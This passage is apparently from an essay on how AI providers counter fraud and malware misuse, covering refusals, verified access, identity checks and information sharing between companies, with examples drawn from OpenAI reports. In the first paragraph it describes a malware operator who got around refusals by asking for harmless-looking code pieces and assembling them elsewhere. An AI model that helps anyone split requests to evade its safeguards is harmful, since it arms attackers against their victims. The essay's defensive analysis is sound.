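Refusals don't depend on the user's conscience, but they only help when a model can recognize a bad request. In October 2025, OpenAI described a Russian-speaking operator developing malware. The model refused clearly malicious requests, so the operator asked for harmless-looking pieces of code instead and probably assembled them elsewhere. Many requests, such as translating a message or building a website, can be part of either fraud or ordinary work, so OpenAI looks for patterns across many conversations.

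OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given this operator abilities they couldn't have obtained from public sources. The company has an interest in that conclusion, and the finding is about its 2025 models. As models become better at hacking, an attacker who has no equally good alternative loses more when a model refuses to help.

Broad refusals can also hurt potential victims. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT up to three times as often to identify scams as to commit them. A model that refused to discuss suspicious messages would inconvenience some fraudsters but deny help to many more of the people they target.

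With verified access, the provider keeps a dangerous capability, such as finding flaws in other people's software, for customers whose identity and purpose it has checked. This makes it harder for criminals to get in and for banned customers to open another account. In the example of the ring that gains 1,000 a week, suppose it now has to spend 1,500 on a new verified identity to replace a banned account. A ban in half of all weeks would cost the ring an average of 750 a week, so it would still profit. A ban in 70% of weeks would cost an average of 1,050, more than the ring gains, so more frequent detection could now deter it.

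The identity check has to be rigorous. Members of one Cambodian ring used ChatGPT to make fake bar association cards for invented lawyers, and the other network produced images of forged passports. Users who were probably in China wrote on behalf of a consulting firm that had a website and staff profiles on LinkedIn. A provider that accepts a scanned document or a company web page would admit all of them. The provider needs to confirm the details with whoever issued the document, though a government can still supply its operators with real papers.

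Verification is also too burdensome for everyday functions. The scammers who posed as lawyers most often used ChatGPT to translate messages, and no provider is going to require everyone who wants a translation to prove their identity. Verified access therefore suits a few dangerous capabilities that most people never need, but it can do little about ordinary fraud.

For fraud and propaganda, sharing information between companies looks more promising, because these operations need many services. The AI provider may see the script, while a social network sees the fake accounts and a bank sees the payments. OpenAI began investigating the second Cambodian network after a tip from WhatsApp, and a tip from Meta led it to the user who wrote about African politics. OpenAI also shares what it learns. When the same text gets 57 views when one account posts it and 150,000 when another does, closing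 the second account does more good than banning the person who generated the text.

OpenAI says it made it harder for the Cambodian network to return, but it hasn't reported whether that worked. Providers could publish how many banned operations they later find again, and how long after the ban. Those figures would measure success against organized offenders better than the number of accounts closed, although they wouldn't distinguish an operation that gave up from one that moved to an open-weight model.
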